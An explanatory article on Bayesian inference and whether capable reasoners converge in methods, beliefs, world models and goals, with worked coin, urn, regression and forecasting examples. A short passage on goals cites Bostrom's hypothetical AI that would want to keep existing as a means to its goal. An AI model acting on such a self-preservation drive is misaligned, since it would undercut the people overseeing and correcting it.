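# Bayesian inference and the convergence of beliefs and world models among capable agents

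## What it means for reasoners to converge

Bayesian inference is a method of revising degrees of belief using evidence. A reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, observes an event, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the event likely. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 paper contains some of its core ideas. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since built theories on it, several of which bear on whether good reasoners end up alike.

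Reasoners could converge in their methods, their beliefs or their whole pictures of the world, and accepting one kind of convergence does not require accepting the others. Convergence of methods would mean that logic, classical statistics and neural networks (programs that learn from data by adjusting large numbers of internal settings) are all forms of Bayesian inference. Convergence of beliefs would mean that rational people must come to agree by talking or by seeing the same evidence. Convergence of world pictures would mean that any sufficiently capable agent, human or artificial, would build the same one. The alternative is that such agents would share at most some of their goals.

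### One update, worked through

Ada has a coin that is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time. She has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so she gives each a probability of 0.5. A degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1 is called a credence. Her credence before she takes a piece of evidence into account is her prior.

The coin lands heads three times in a row. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 if the coin is biased and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 if it is fair. These are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. Ada multiplies each prior by its likelihood and gets 0.256 for the biased coin and 0.0625 for the fair one. She then divides each product by their sum, 0.3185, so that they add up to 1. This gives her posteriors, the credences she holds after the evidence, of about 0.80 that the coin is biased and 0.20 that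 it is fair.

Bayes' theorem is the general form of the calculation. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E), the probability of the evidence over all the hypotheses together, is the sum that Ada divided by. Because her priors were equal they cancel, and the whole thing shortens to 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same operation in two steps. Ada first sets to zero her credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, here every run of three flips that includes a tail. She then multiplies her remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Using a common factor preserves the ratios between them, which is desirable because evidence that is true in two possibilities gives no reason to favour one over the other.

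Unequal priors make a large difference. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that comes up positive ten times as often for the sick as for the healthy. A positive result is fairly strong evidence, but it raises the patient's probability of having the disease to only about 1%. Neyman adds that a patient with five test results would also have to know how the tests depend on each other, since two tests that tend to go wrong together provide less evidence than two independent ones. Real reasoners face this problem all the time, and usually nobody has the information needed to solve it.

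Bayes' theorem specifies how Ada should update her prior but not which prior she should start with, and much of the disagreement about convergence comes from that gap.

### Four kinds of convergence

Discussions of whether good reasoners converge often run together four claims that need separate evidence.

Convergence of method is the claim that all good reasoning has one form. Statisticians disagree even about how to forecast Ada's fourth flip. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, contrast two approaches. A frequentist, who takes a probability to be a long-run frequency rather than a degree of belief, would typically estimate the unknown quantity and plug the estimate into the forecast. The biased coin fits three heads best, so a frequentist who picks the best-fitting hypothesis forecasts heads with probability 0.80.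 A Bayesian averages over both coins, weighting each by its posterior, and gets 0.74. People who believe in convergence of method regard plugging in an estimate as a rough version of averaging, at least where plugging in works well, rather than as a method with its own justification.

Credences can also converge through conversation, when people start from the same prior but have seen different evidence. Suppose Ben shares Ada's prior of 0.5 but missed her three flips and watched three later ones, all tails. His credence that the coin is biased is 0.06, against her 0.80. If they tell each other their credences, each can work out how strongly the other's flips counted for or against bias, combine that with their own flips, and arrive at 0.21. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot go on disagreeing once their credences are common knowledge (each knows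 them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end).

Convergence of credence by experience reverses the set-up, since the reasoners have different priors but see the same evidence. If Cleo watches Ada's flips with a prior of 0.1 that the coin is biased, then after three heads Cleo's credence is 0.31 and Ada's is 0.80. The gap between them has grown from 0.40 to 0.49. After ten heads in a row, their credences are 0.92 and 0.99, and their forecasts for the next flip have moved from 0.53 and 0.65 to 0.78 and 0.80. Probability theorists use the term "merging of opinions" for the way two people's predictions approach each other as they see the same growing evidence.

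The most ambitious claim is that the world models of capable agents converge, meaning that the agents come to divide up the world using the same concepts and to expect the same consequences from the same actions. Even complete agreement on forecasts does not establish that their world models have converged.

### Same forecasts, different worlds

Ada and Ben sit in front of a closed machine that shows a red or a blue light each time it runs. Ada thinks it contains something like a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally credible. Ben thinks it contains an urn that started with one red ball and one blue. He believes that on each run the machine draws a ball at random, shows its colour, and returns it to the urn with another ball of the same colour. This is called a Pólya urn.

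Both give red a probability of 1/2 on the first run. After red comes up, the urn in Ben's model holds two red balls out of three, so he forecasts 2/3. Ada shifts her credence towards the biases that favour red, and when she averages over the possible biases she also gets 2/3. After another red they both forecast 3/4. They both give the sequence red, red, blue a probability of 1/12, and they agree about every other sequence too. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes how draws from a Pólya urn can be read as flips of a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior on the bias when the urn starts with one ball of each colour.

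So no record of the lights, however long, will favour Ada over Ben, even though they believe in different machines. Both expect the share of reds to settle to some value over many runs. Ada thinks that value was fixed before the first run, while Ben thinks it arose from the luck of the early draws. Their forecasts differ once somebody interferes with the machine. Suppose an engineer forces it to draw red on its first run. Ben raises his forecast of red on the second run to 2/3, because the urn now contains an extra red ball. Ada stays at 1/2, because a forced result carries no information about the bias.

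Fortini and Petrone make a related point with a more ordinary urn, which holds a fixed but unknown mixture of balls. A statistician who thinks the order of the draws is uninformative assigns the same probabilities as if somebody had first picked the mixture at random from a prior, even though nobody did. In their view, the assumption about order describes how the statistician uses information, not the mechanism that produces the draws.

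### Capable agents, world models and goals

In this debate, "capable" can mean either good at prediction or good at achieving many goals. A weather-forecasting program can be excellent at prediction without trying to achieve anything. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter adopted the second meaning after examining more than 70 existing definitions of intelligence. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* gives their definition, which is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combines the two meanings. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

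Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define success at many goals more exactly in *General agents contain world models*, using two numbers, a depth n and a failure rate δ. The depth is the largest number of sub-goals, to be reached in order, that a goal may contain. On every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a sequence of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the best possible robot would succeed 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition requires only competence, so the agent need not obey the axioms that economists use to define rational choice.

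A world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict the consequences of actions or events. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) says the term is still ambiguous because engineers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system. Zhu also points out that a model need not reproduce every detail of its object, only selected properties that suit some purpose. This leaves open whether agents with different purposes would select the same properties.

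AI research uses two narrower definitions. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation, within a stated error, of the probability that each action in each situation leads to each next situation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, leave actions out and require only that a network internally represent the current state of the world in a form that some simple function can extract. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents the robot's position on a floor plan of the living room. They do not infer a world model from good performance alone. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

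Whether two agents count as alike can depend on the definition used. Ada and Ben, in front of their machine, each need to remember only how many reds and how many blues have come up. An observer might conclude from these counts alone that they have the same model, but would conclude that they don't by comparing what each expects after a forced draw.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Bostrom imagines an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It would have an instrumental reason to stay in existence, because it could then count more sand, even if it didn't value survival for its own sake, as most humans do. Bostrom also gives the example of filing a tax return, a goal that many people share but hardly anyone has as a final goal.

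### Who holds what

The opposed positions run roughly as follows.

- Many Bayesian statisticians, with allies in philosophy and machine learning, hold that any method that learns well is Bayesian inference, exactly or approximately. Frequentist statisticians, and a good number of machine-learning researchers, regard Bayesian inference as one method among several.
- Economists who work with common priors hold that honest and rational people cannot knowingly persist in a disagreement. Other economists, and many philosophers, reject the assumption that everyone starts from one prior.
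- Philosophers who accept Bayesian inference divide over which priors it allows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the split, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further rules, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.
- Some statisticians and philosophers of science expect enough shared evidence to wear away differences of prior. Others, economists among them, think that some differences can outlast any amount of it.
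- In machine learning, Richens and colleagues hold that an agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the contrary view in 1991: the world is its own best model, and intelligent behaviour can do without an internal one.
- Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because different networks increasingly encode the same inputs in similar ways. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the similarity and rejects that explanation of it, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the similarity may be spurious correlation.
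- Bostrom and many researchers in AI safety hold that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and that capable agents will nevertheless share some instrumental goals. Some moral philosophers think that a fully rational agent would recognise moral truths and be moved by them, in which case final goals might converge too.

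## The view that every successful method is Bayesian underneath

The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended the view that successful methods are Bayesian underneath for most of his career. In *Probability Theory* (2003), he argued that the rules of probability are the only consistent rules for any reasoning from incomplete information. He treated frequentist calculations as special cases of those rules, useful in simple problems with independent repetitions and no relevant prior information, and he thought real problems hardly ever meet those conditions. He held that significance tests and other devices statisticians had invented outside the rules each work in the small area they were made for but give absurd results in extreme cases.

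Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, extended the claim to all minds in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, an essay in the online collection Read the Sequences. He argues that if a mind starts with no mutual information with some part of its surroundings, meaning that knowing the mind's state wouldn't help you predict the state of the surroundings, and later has 10 bits, it must have met evidence and processed at least some of it in the right direction. Otherwise it would have created information from nothing, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. He concludes that a mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian".

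This argument establishes less than it seems to. A thermometer also gains mutual information with the room around it, and there is little point in crediting it with a prior. A newborn animal may have accurate expectations that it got from natural selection and never inferred. Yudkowsky covers such cases by also counting Bayesian structure that appears only in the surrounding processes (here, evolution), but then the claim is very hard to refute, and we learn little from it about how the animal's own brain works. He is aware of this danger, and writes that someone has "nothing but a password" if they know that a form of thinking is Bayesian but don't know how it is.

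People who call a method "really Bayesian" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that there is some prior for which a Bayesian would give the same answers. A stronger claim is that the method approximates Bayesian inference from a prior that somebody might reasonably hold. The strongest is that Bayesian inference is the standard that explains the method's success, so the method works to the extent that it comes close to Bayesian inference and fails where it departs from it.

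A method can have a Bayesian description even if it learns nothing. For example, a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every day, whatever the weather has been, gives the same answers as a Bayesian who was certain from the start that each day has an independent 70% chance of rain.

Jaynes sought to establish the explanatory claim, but with a restriction missing from the slogan. He wrote that neither the Bayesian nor the frequentist approach is universally applicable. Bayes' theorem needs a list of hypotheses with priors and likelihoods, and many scientific problems never develop far enough for anyone to specify one. For those he recommended the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out probabilities that fit the known facts. He thought probability theory as an extension of logic was universal, and his main evidence for that was a theorem.

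### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability from requirements that do not mention probability. *Plausible Reasoning*, part of a draft of Jaynes's book, presents the derivation as the design of a robot. The robot must represent every degree of plausibility as a real number. Its reasoning must agree qualitatively with common sense, and it must be consistent, so that two routes to the same conclusion give the same number.

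Take two propositions A and B, and background information C. To judge whether both are true, the robot can first ask how plausible B is, and then how plausible A is once it has accepted B. The separate plausibilities of A and B would not be enough. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that the person has a brown right eye, but hardly plausible that both are true. So there must be some function F for which

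(A and B, given C) = F[(B given C), (A given B and C)].

With three propositions the robot can group the first two together or the last two. Consistency requires the same result either way:

F[F(x, y), z] = F[x, F(y, z)].

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation, and many reasonable-looking rules don't satisfy it. Suppose the robot combined plausibilities by averaging them. With 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, averaging the first two first gives 0.55, while averaging the last two first gives 0.40. Multiplication gives 0.064 either way. Cox showed that if F is smooth and increases whenever either of its inputs does, then F is multiplication after a change of scale. This yields the product rule, P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B).

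A similar argument covers negation. The plausibility that A is false must depend on the plausibility that A is true in a way that fits the product rule, so the robot can choose its scale to make the two add up to 1. Bayes' theorem then follows in one line of algebra, because the product rule can start from A or from B and the two versions must be equal. A robot that used odds instead of probabilities would write down different numbers but reason in the same way.

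The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has questioned how much of this follows from common sense. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, he recalls a rule that Dubois and Prade had studied, which gives "A and B" the lower of the two plausibilities. The rule satisfies the associativity equation, but no change of scale turns it into multiplication, and Cox's smoothness requirement excludes it. Halpern also constructed a counterexample that the requirement does not exclude. It is a system of beliefs over finitely many possibilities whose function F is smooth and strictly increasing for all plausibilities above zero, yet no change of scale turns its plausibilities into probabilities.

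His example works because the step with three propositions proves the associativity equation only for numbers x, y and z that the robot actually assigns to some chain of propositions. Ada, with two possible coins and three flips, has 16 possibilities, so she has only finitely many such triples. Everywhere else, F may violate the equation without making her beliefs inconsistent. Paris closes this gap in a rigorous proof by assuming that the agent's conditional beliefs come as close as one likes to every triple of numbers between 0 and 1. No finite set of possibilities can satisfy this assumption, and Halpern did not find it natural.

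Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Coxs Theorem for Finite Domains*, replied that Cox had made the assumption that rules out the counterexample. Halpern conceded that in 1946 Cox had explicitly required the associativity equation to hold for all numbers, whether or not anybody's beliefs took those values. Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, a mailing-list post, took this as an admission that Halpern had not refuted any theorem of Cox's, and added that by 1978 Cox had explained the rules in a way that made the assumption unnecessary. Halpern thought the concession made the theorem no more persuasive and possibly less. He could see only one justification for requiring associativity everywhere, which was that the other assumptions already imply it for some of the values that an agent's beliefs take. Cox's proof also requires a complicated equation for negation to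 hold for all numbers, which Halpern found hard to regard as a natural requirement.

One repair for finite cases adds irrelevant events, such as the tosses of a fair coin, to the agent's world until there are enough intermediate degrees of belief, but the agent must then have opinions about those events too. Another requires the same F for every problem the agent might meet, which Halpern thinks fits what Cox and Jaynes had in mind. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) proves a related uniqueness result for finite domains, in which plausibilities correspond to probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers.

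The mathematics is therefore sound given its premises, but the premises are disputed. Representing each belief by a single number implies that any two beliefs can be compared in strength, which Halpern calls a strong assumption. Jaynes answered that attempts to start from comparisons alone had led to the same final rules. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* reports Colyvan's objection that one of Cox's requirements presumes the law of the excluded middle (that every proposition is either true or false).

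Even if we grant all its premises, Cox's theorem is about consistency, and an inconsistent method can still do well. *Plausible Reasoning* acknowledges that most computer programs for inference violate the theorem's requirements and that each is presumably usable somewhere, though inconsistencies appear when people apply it more widely.

### Deduction as a limiting case

If probability extends logic, ordinary deduction should reappear when credences reach 0 or 1. In an example from Jaynes, A is "it will start to rain by 10 am" and B is "the sky will be cloudy before 10 am". Rain requires clouds, so A implies B, and "A and B" has the same probability as A. The product rule then gives P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 1, so a reasoner who learns A becomes certain of B. If the sky stays clear instead, "A and not B" has probability 0, so the reasoner becomes certain that it will not rain by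 10 am. These are the two classical patterns of deduction from a conditional, modus ponens and modus tollens.

Deduction has no use for the news that the sky is cloudy, because clouds do not prove rain. The product rule does:

P(A given B) = P(A) / P(B).

The denominator is at most 1, so seeing clouds can never make rain less probable. If the prior for rain is 0.2 and the prior for clouds is 0.5, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain to 0.4. Conversely, if a perfect forecaster announced that it would not rain, the probability of clouds would drop from 0.5 to 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38, because rain was one reason to expect clouds. Knuth's *Deriving Laws from Ordering Relations* describes Cox's contribution as generalising implication between statements to degrees of implication.

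Jaynes's best-known example is even weaker in form. A policeman hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The man might be the owner, who was coming home from a masquerade without his key and is protecting his stock after a passing lorry threw a stone through the glass. The policeman has no proof, yet he is almost certain that the man is a burglar. Suppose that one man in a thousand on that street is a burglar, and that the chance of finding a given man in such a scene is 1 in 100 if he is a burglar and 1 in 10 million if he is honest. The posterior probability of burglary is then about 99%, mainly because the last figure is so small. Jaynes remarks that if policemen came across innocent men in this position several times a night, they would soon learn to ignore them.

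The extended theory describes the policeman better than it describes a mathematician who is still looking for a proof. Jaynes treats it as a basic axiom that a reasoner must find two statements equally plausible whenever each is true if and only if the other is, even when proving the connection takes "immense mathematical labor." A reasoner who obeyed this would be certain of every theorem before anyone had proved it. Yet Jaynes himself cites George Pólya's demonstration that mathematicians rely on weak inferences most of the time, for example when they grow more confident in a conjecture because its consequences check out.

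### The Dutch book argument

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed a different defence of the probability rules, based on self-interest. It uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose Ben has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. He considers 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p a fair price for one that pays £1 if it does not. A bookmaker sells him both for £1.10. Exactly one will pay, so Ben loses 10p whether or not it rains. If his credences had added up to 0.9, the bookmaker would have bought the two tickets from him for 90p, and Ben would have lost 10p because he would have had to pay out £1 on one of them.

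Nobody can do this to a person whose credences obey the probability rules. Each fair bet has an expected value of zero by those credences, so any finite collection of fair bets does too. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value.

The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument from credences held at one time to how credences are updated. Ada's posterior for the biased coin after three heads should be 0.80. If she plans to move only to 0.60, a bookmaker who knows this can make her lose money however the flips land. Before the flips, he sells her a ticket for 80p that pays £1 if the coin is biased, and promises a refund unless all three flips are heads. He also offers a side bet in which she wins 13.6p if all three are heads and loses 6.4p otherwise. She thinks the bet is fair because she gives three heads a probability of 0.32. If any flip is tails,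 she gets her refund and loses 6.4p on the side bet. If all three are heads, she wins 13.6p but now values her ticket at 60p and sells it back at that price, losing 20p on it, so she is again down 6.4p overall.

The bookmaker needs to know the agent's plan in advance, and the agent must be willing to take every bet she considers fair, so people can protect their money by declining to bet. Defenders reply that the loss is only a symptom of the real fault, which is valuing the same prospects in two incompatible ways. That may be right, but it applies only to people who state credences. A frequentist who reports an estimate of a coin's bias has stated no credence about it, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

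### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's theorem, from the 1940s, does apply to the frequentist, because it concerns what a method does with data and how bad its mistakes are. Suppose Ada sees one flip and must guess which coin she has. If she does not randomise, she has four possible rules.

| Rule | Chance of error if the coin is fair | Chance of error if it is biased | Prior for "biased" at which the rule is best |
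|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "fair" | 0 | 1 | up to 0.38 |
| Guess "biased" on heads, "fair" on tails | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| Always guess "biased" | 1 | 0 | 0.71 and above |
| Guess "fair" on heads, "biased" on tails | 0.5 | 0.8 | none |

Guessing "fair" on heads and "biased" on tails is a bad idea whatever Ada believes. The opposite rule has the same chance of error if the coin is fair and a lower one if it is biased. Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. The other three rules are all admissible, and each is the rule a Bayesian with a suitable prior would follow.

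Wald proved more generally that every admissible rule minimises expected loss under some prior if there are finitely many states of the world, the statistician may randomise between rules, and the set of achievable error rates includes its boundary. To see why in the coin example, we can plot each rule as a point, with its error rate for the fair coin on one axis and for the biased coin on the other. Randomising between two rules gives the points on the line between them, so the achievable points form a convex shape. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge of this shape. A straight line can touch the edge at that point without cutting into the shape, and its slope gives the prior odds between the two coins.

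When the unknown quantity can be any real number, some admissible rules are not Bayesian for any genuine prior. Under squared-error loss, one such rule is to take the average of repeated measurements with Gaussian noise. This average is only the limit of Bayesian estimates as the prior becomes infinitely wide. Every admissible rule is Bayesian if the unknown quantity is confined to a closed and bounded range and expected loss varies continuously with it.

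Admissibility is too weak a requirement for Wald's theorem to explain why methods succeed. The rule "always guess fair" is admissible even though it ignores the evidence. The theorem guarantees that a good method has a Bayesian description or is a limit of methods that do, but the same is true of some useless methods. Explaining a particular method's success also requires identifying the prior it corresponds to and asking whether anyone would believe that prior.

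### Ridge regression and the minimax estimate

Yudkowsky expected sceptics to cite regularised linear regression as an ad hoc method that works amazingly well, but its most common form, ridge regression, supports his view.

Linear regression predicts a quantity y by multiplying each input x by a weight w and adding up the results. Least squares, the classical way to choose the weights, minimises the sum of squared prediction errors. With many inputs and little data it tends to produce wildly large weights that fit the noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights and minimises

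sum of (y − prediction)² + λ × sum of w²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A Bayesian would start with assumptions. Suppose the noise in y is Gaussian with variance σ², and the prior for each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ². The posterior probability density of a set of weights is then proportional to

exp(−sum of (y − prediction)² / 2σ²) × exp(−sum of w² / 2τ²).

The most probable weights make this product as large as possible, or, equivalently, make minus its logarithm as small as possible. Taking the logarithm and multiplying through by 2σ² leaves

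sum of (y − prediction)² + (σ² / τ²) × sum of w².

This is the ridge formula with λ = σ²/τ², the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. With a single input, the ridge weight is Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 20 and Σx² is 10, least squares gives a weight of 2. With a noise variance of 4 and a prior variance of 2, λ is 2 and the weight shrinks to 1.67. A narrower prior, with a variance of 0.4, raises λ to 10 and shrinks the weight to 1.

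The derivation is partly explanatory, since most weights in most problems probably are modest, and the formula shows why noisier data call for a stronger penalty. But engineers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out data, without consulting their beliefs about the weights. The Bayesian reading fits the lasso, a close relative of ridge regression, less well. The lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, which corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at zero. It often sets many weights to exactly zero, because its estimate is only the peak of the posterior. A Bayesian who held that prior would use the whole posterior, which, like the prior, gives zero probability to any weight being exactly zero.

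Estimating a coin's bias shows the difference between a description and a belief more clearly. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 flips.

- Maximum likelihood, the standard frequentist method, picks the bias that makes the data most probable: 60/100 = 0.600.
- A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior and reports the posterior average gets 61/102 = 0.598.
- The minimax rule, which keeps the worst possible expected squared error as small as it can be, gives 65/110 = 0.591.

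With 100 flips, the three methods give nearly the same estimate. With only Ada's three heads, they put the probability of heads at 1.00, 0.80 and 0.82, and the maximum likelihood estimate of 1.00 implies that tails is impossible.

The minimax rule gives exactly the estimate a Bayesian would report with a Beta(5, 5) prior, even though it is designed to guard against the worst case without considering how probable that case is. This prior is a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0.5, and it has the same effect on the estimate as adding five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails to the data. The rule's expected squared error is about 0.0021 whatever the true bias. The error for maximum likelihood is 0.0025 if the coin is fair but only 0.0009 if it lands heads 90% of the time, so the minimax rule is more accurate when the coin is close to fair and less accurate when it is strongly biased.

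The 5 in that prior is half the square root of the number of flips, so the minimax rule corresponds to Beta(10, 10) for 400 flips and Beta(50, 50) for 10,000. Beta(50, 50) is about three times as narrow as Beta(5, 5). If these priors were real beliefs, a statistician who planned 10,000 flips would have to be far more confident beforehand that the coin was nearly fair than one who planned 100. That would be very odd, because the planned number of flips is not evidence about the coin. The minimax rule matches Bayesian inference with some prior at every sample size, but no single prior works for all of them.

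### Solomonoff induction as the ideal

If Bayesian inference is to be the standard for every method, the standard needs a specific prior. Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious one in the 1960s, and it is easiest to understand by starting with how forecasts are scored.

*Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, another essay by Yudkowsky, describes a light that flashes red, blue or green, with a reward for the forecaster after each flash. If the reward equals the probability placed on the winning colour, the forecaster can earn more by exaggerating. When red comes up 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, a forecaster who announces those figures earns 0.44 on average, and one who puts everything on red earns 0.60. Yudkowsky also requires the total score to be the same whether the experimenter scores two flashes separately or as one double event. A forecaster who gives green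 60%, and then gives blue 25% after green comes up, has given the pair 15%. Since the two probabilities are multiplied but their scores must be added, the score has to be the logarithm of the probability. Honest forecasts also have the best expected score under that rule.

Under this score, a Bayesian who averages over several hypotheses can trail any one of them by no more than a fixed amount, which depends on the prior probability she gave it. Ada gave three heads a probability of 0.3185, while the biased-coin hypothesis gave them 0.512. Her figure had to be at least half as large because half of her prior was on the biased coin. In base-2 logarithms, she trails that hypothesis by 0.68 bits, and she can never trail it by more than 1 bit, however long the sequence runs. For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1024, the limit would be 10 bits. The bound holds for every possible sequence, even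 if neither coin is in use. Forecasting methods outside the Bayesian tradition, such as exponential weights, have guarantees of the same kind.

Solomonoff applied this to every hypothesis that a computer can express. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it a program made of random bits. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

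M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

where the sum leaves out programs that merely add surplus bits to one already counted. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple explanations start with most of the credence. The forecast that the next symbol will be 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x), which is ordinary Bayesian updating.

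Suppose some program can compute the probabilities of the process that generates the data, and the shortest such program is K bits long, where K depends on the choice of machine. Solomonoff proved that the squared differences between his forecasts and the true probabilities, summed over an endless sequence of symbols, have an expected total of at most about 0.35 × K. For a process that takes 100 bits to describe, the expected total is at most about 35. Each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 3,500 over the whole sequence. The forecaster needs to know only that the process is computable.

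No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. For any forecasting program, one can construct a binary sequence whose next symbol is always the one to which the program assigns the lower probability (with ties going to 0). The program never gives the correct symbol a probability above one half, however much of the sequence it has processed. But the sequence is computable, since one can generate it by running the program, so Solomonoff induction would learn it. No program can therefore match Solomonoff induction on every computable sequence. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but there is no general way to calculate how much error remains.

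## The view that Bayesian inference is one method among several

Pluralists accept Bayes' theorem, and many use Bayesian methods, but they deny that Bayesian inference explains why every other method succeeds. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues their case in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. He dismisses the Dutch book argument because he would rather match reality than be internally consistent. Wald's complete class theorem guarantees that for any given rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well, but it gives no way to find that Bayesian rule and no assurance that it is any good. Steinhardt concludes that the theorem shows only that every local optimum is Bayesian. A local optimum is a rule that nobody can improve in one state without making it worse in another, and many such rules are terrible.

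Suppose two statisticians must estimate a coin's bias from 100 flips. One always answers 0.9 without looking at the flips. His rule is admissible, because any rule that ever gives another answer does worse when the bias is 0.9. The other reports the share of heads but has lost the record of the last flip. Her rule is inadmissible, because using all 100 flips would never be worse and would usually be better. But if the coin is fair, her expected squared error is 0.0025 and his is 0.16. Steinhardt would rather have an inadmissible rule that is close to the best, like hers, than an admissible one that is far from it. He adds that frequentists offer ways to pick a good rule, such as minimising the worst-case loss.

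Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Bayesianism is a "coherent background epistemology", a theory of what makes any belief justified, and was never meant to be a toolbox of algorithms. In his view, when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why, regardless of who invented the algorithm or how.

The two then argued over a puzzle that Steinhardt had set. Someone hides a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, with the rest drawn from a Gaussian distribution. You see several weighted sums of the list, with known random weights, and must recover the list. The puzzle supplies the prior and likelihood that Bayesian inference needs. But if 10 of 1,000 entries are non-zero, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of positions for them, and a direct Bayesian calculation would have to weigh them all. A method related to the lasso almost always finds the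 exact answer quickly if there are enough sums. Yudkowsky answered that this showed only that one algorithm is better than another at finding the best point on a landscape defined by Bayesian probability. To discredit an epistemology, he argued, one would have to show that it gives a wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge.

This reply does not answer Steinhardt's complaint, because it gives up any claim that Bayesianism determines which algorithm a statistician should run. Pluralists think that matters because so many useful methods came from outside Bayesianism. *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a forum dialogue, lists among them the bootstrap, a way to estimate the uncertainty of a result without using a prior. Steinhardt gave no case in which an ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power gets the wrong answer, but he asked why every success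 should have a Bayesian explanation, given that frequentist statistics has solved many problems too. Yudkowsky said that neural networks had also solved many problems without being good epistemology, and based his case on the theorems.

### Prediction with expert advice

Steinhardt's best evidence is a family of forecasting methods that work without any assumption about where the data come from. Dora knows nothing about horses, but before each race she hears the bets that N tipsters recommend. The exponential weights algorithm tells her what to do:

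1. Give every tipster a weight of 1.
2. Before each race, split the stake among the recommended bets in proportion to the tipsters' weights.
3. After the race, score each tipster with a loss between 0 and 1. Dora's own loss is the weighted average of theirs.
4. Multiply each tipster's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a number called the learning rate, and return to step 2.

With three tipsters and η = 0.69, a loss of 1 halves a tipster's weight. If only the first tipster is wrong in the first race, the weights become 1/2, 1 and 1, so Dora puts 20%, 40% and 40% of her next stake on their bets. If the first two are wrong in the second race, the weights become 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so she puts 57% of her next stake on the third tipster's bet.

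Dora's regret is her total loss minus that of the tipster who turns out to be best. To limit it, we can follow the total weight of all the tipsters, which starts at N. If the best tipster's total loss is L, that tipster's weight ends at e^(−ηL), so the total cannot end any lower. On the other side, a race in which Dora loses an amount d multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηd + η²/8), so large losses for Dora would make the total small. After T races, these two facts together give

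regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The term (ln N)/η is the price of not knowing at the start whom to trust, and ηT/8 is the price of overreacting to single races. Setting η to sqrt((8 ln N)/T) balances them, and the regret is then at most

sqrt((T/2) ln N).

With a billion tipsters and 10,000 races, Dora loses at most about 322 more than the best tipster, or 0.03 a race. If the best tipster loses 4,000 in total, she loses at most about 4,322. This holds however the results are correlated, even if somebody who knows her algorithm has rigged them. She needs only one good tipster among the billion, but her predictions will be useless if all of theirs are.

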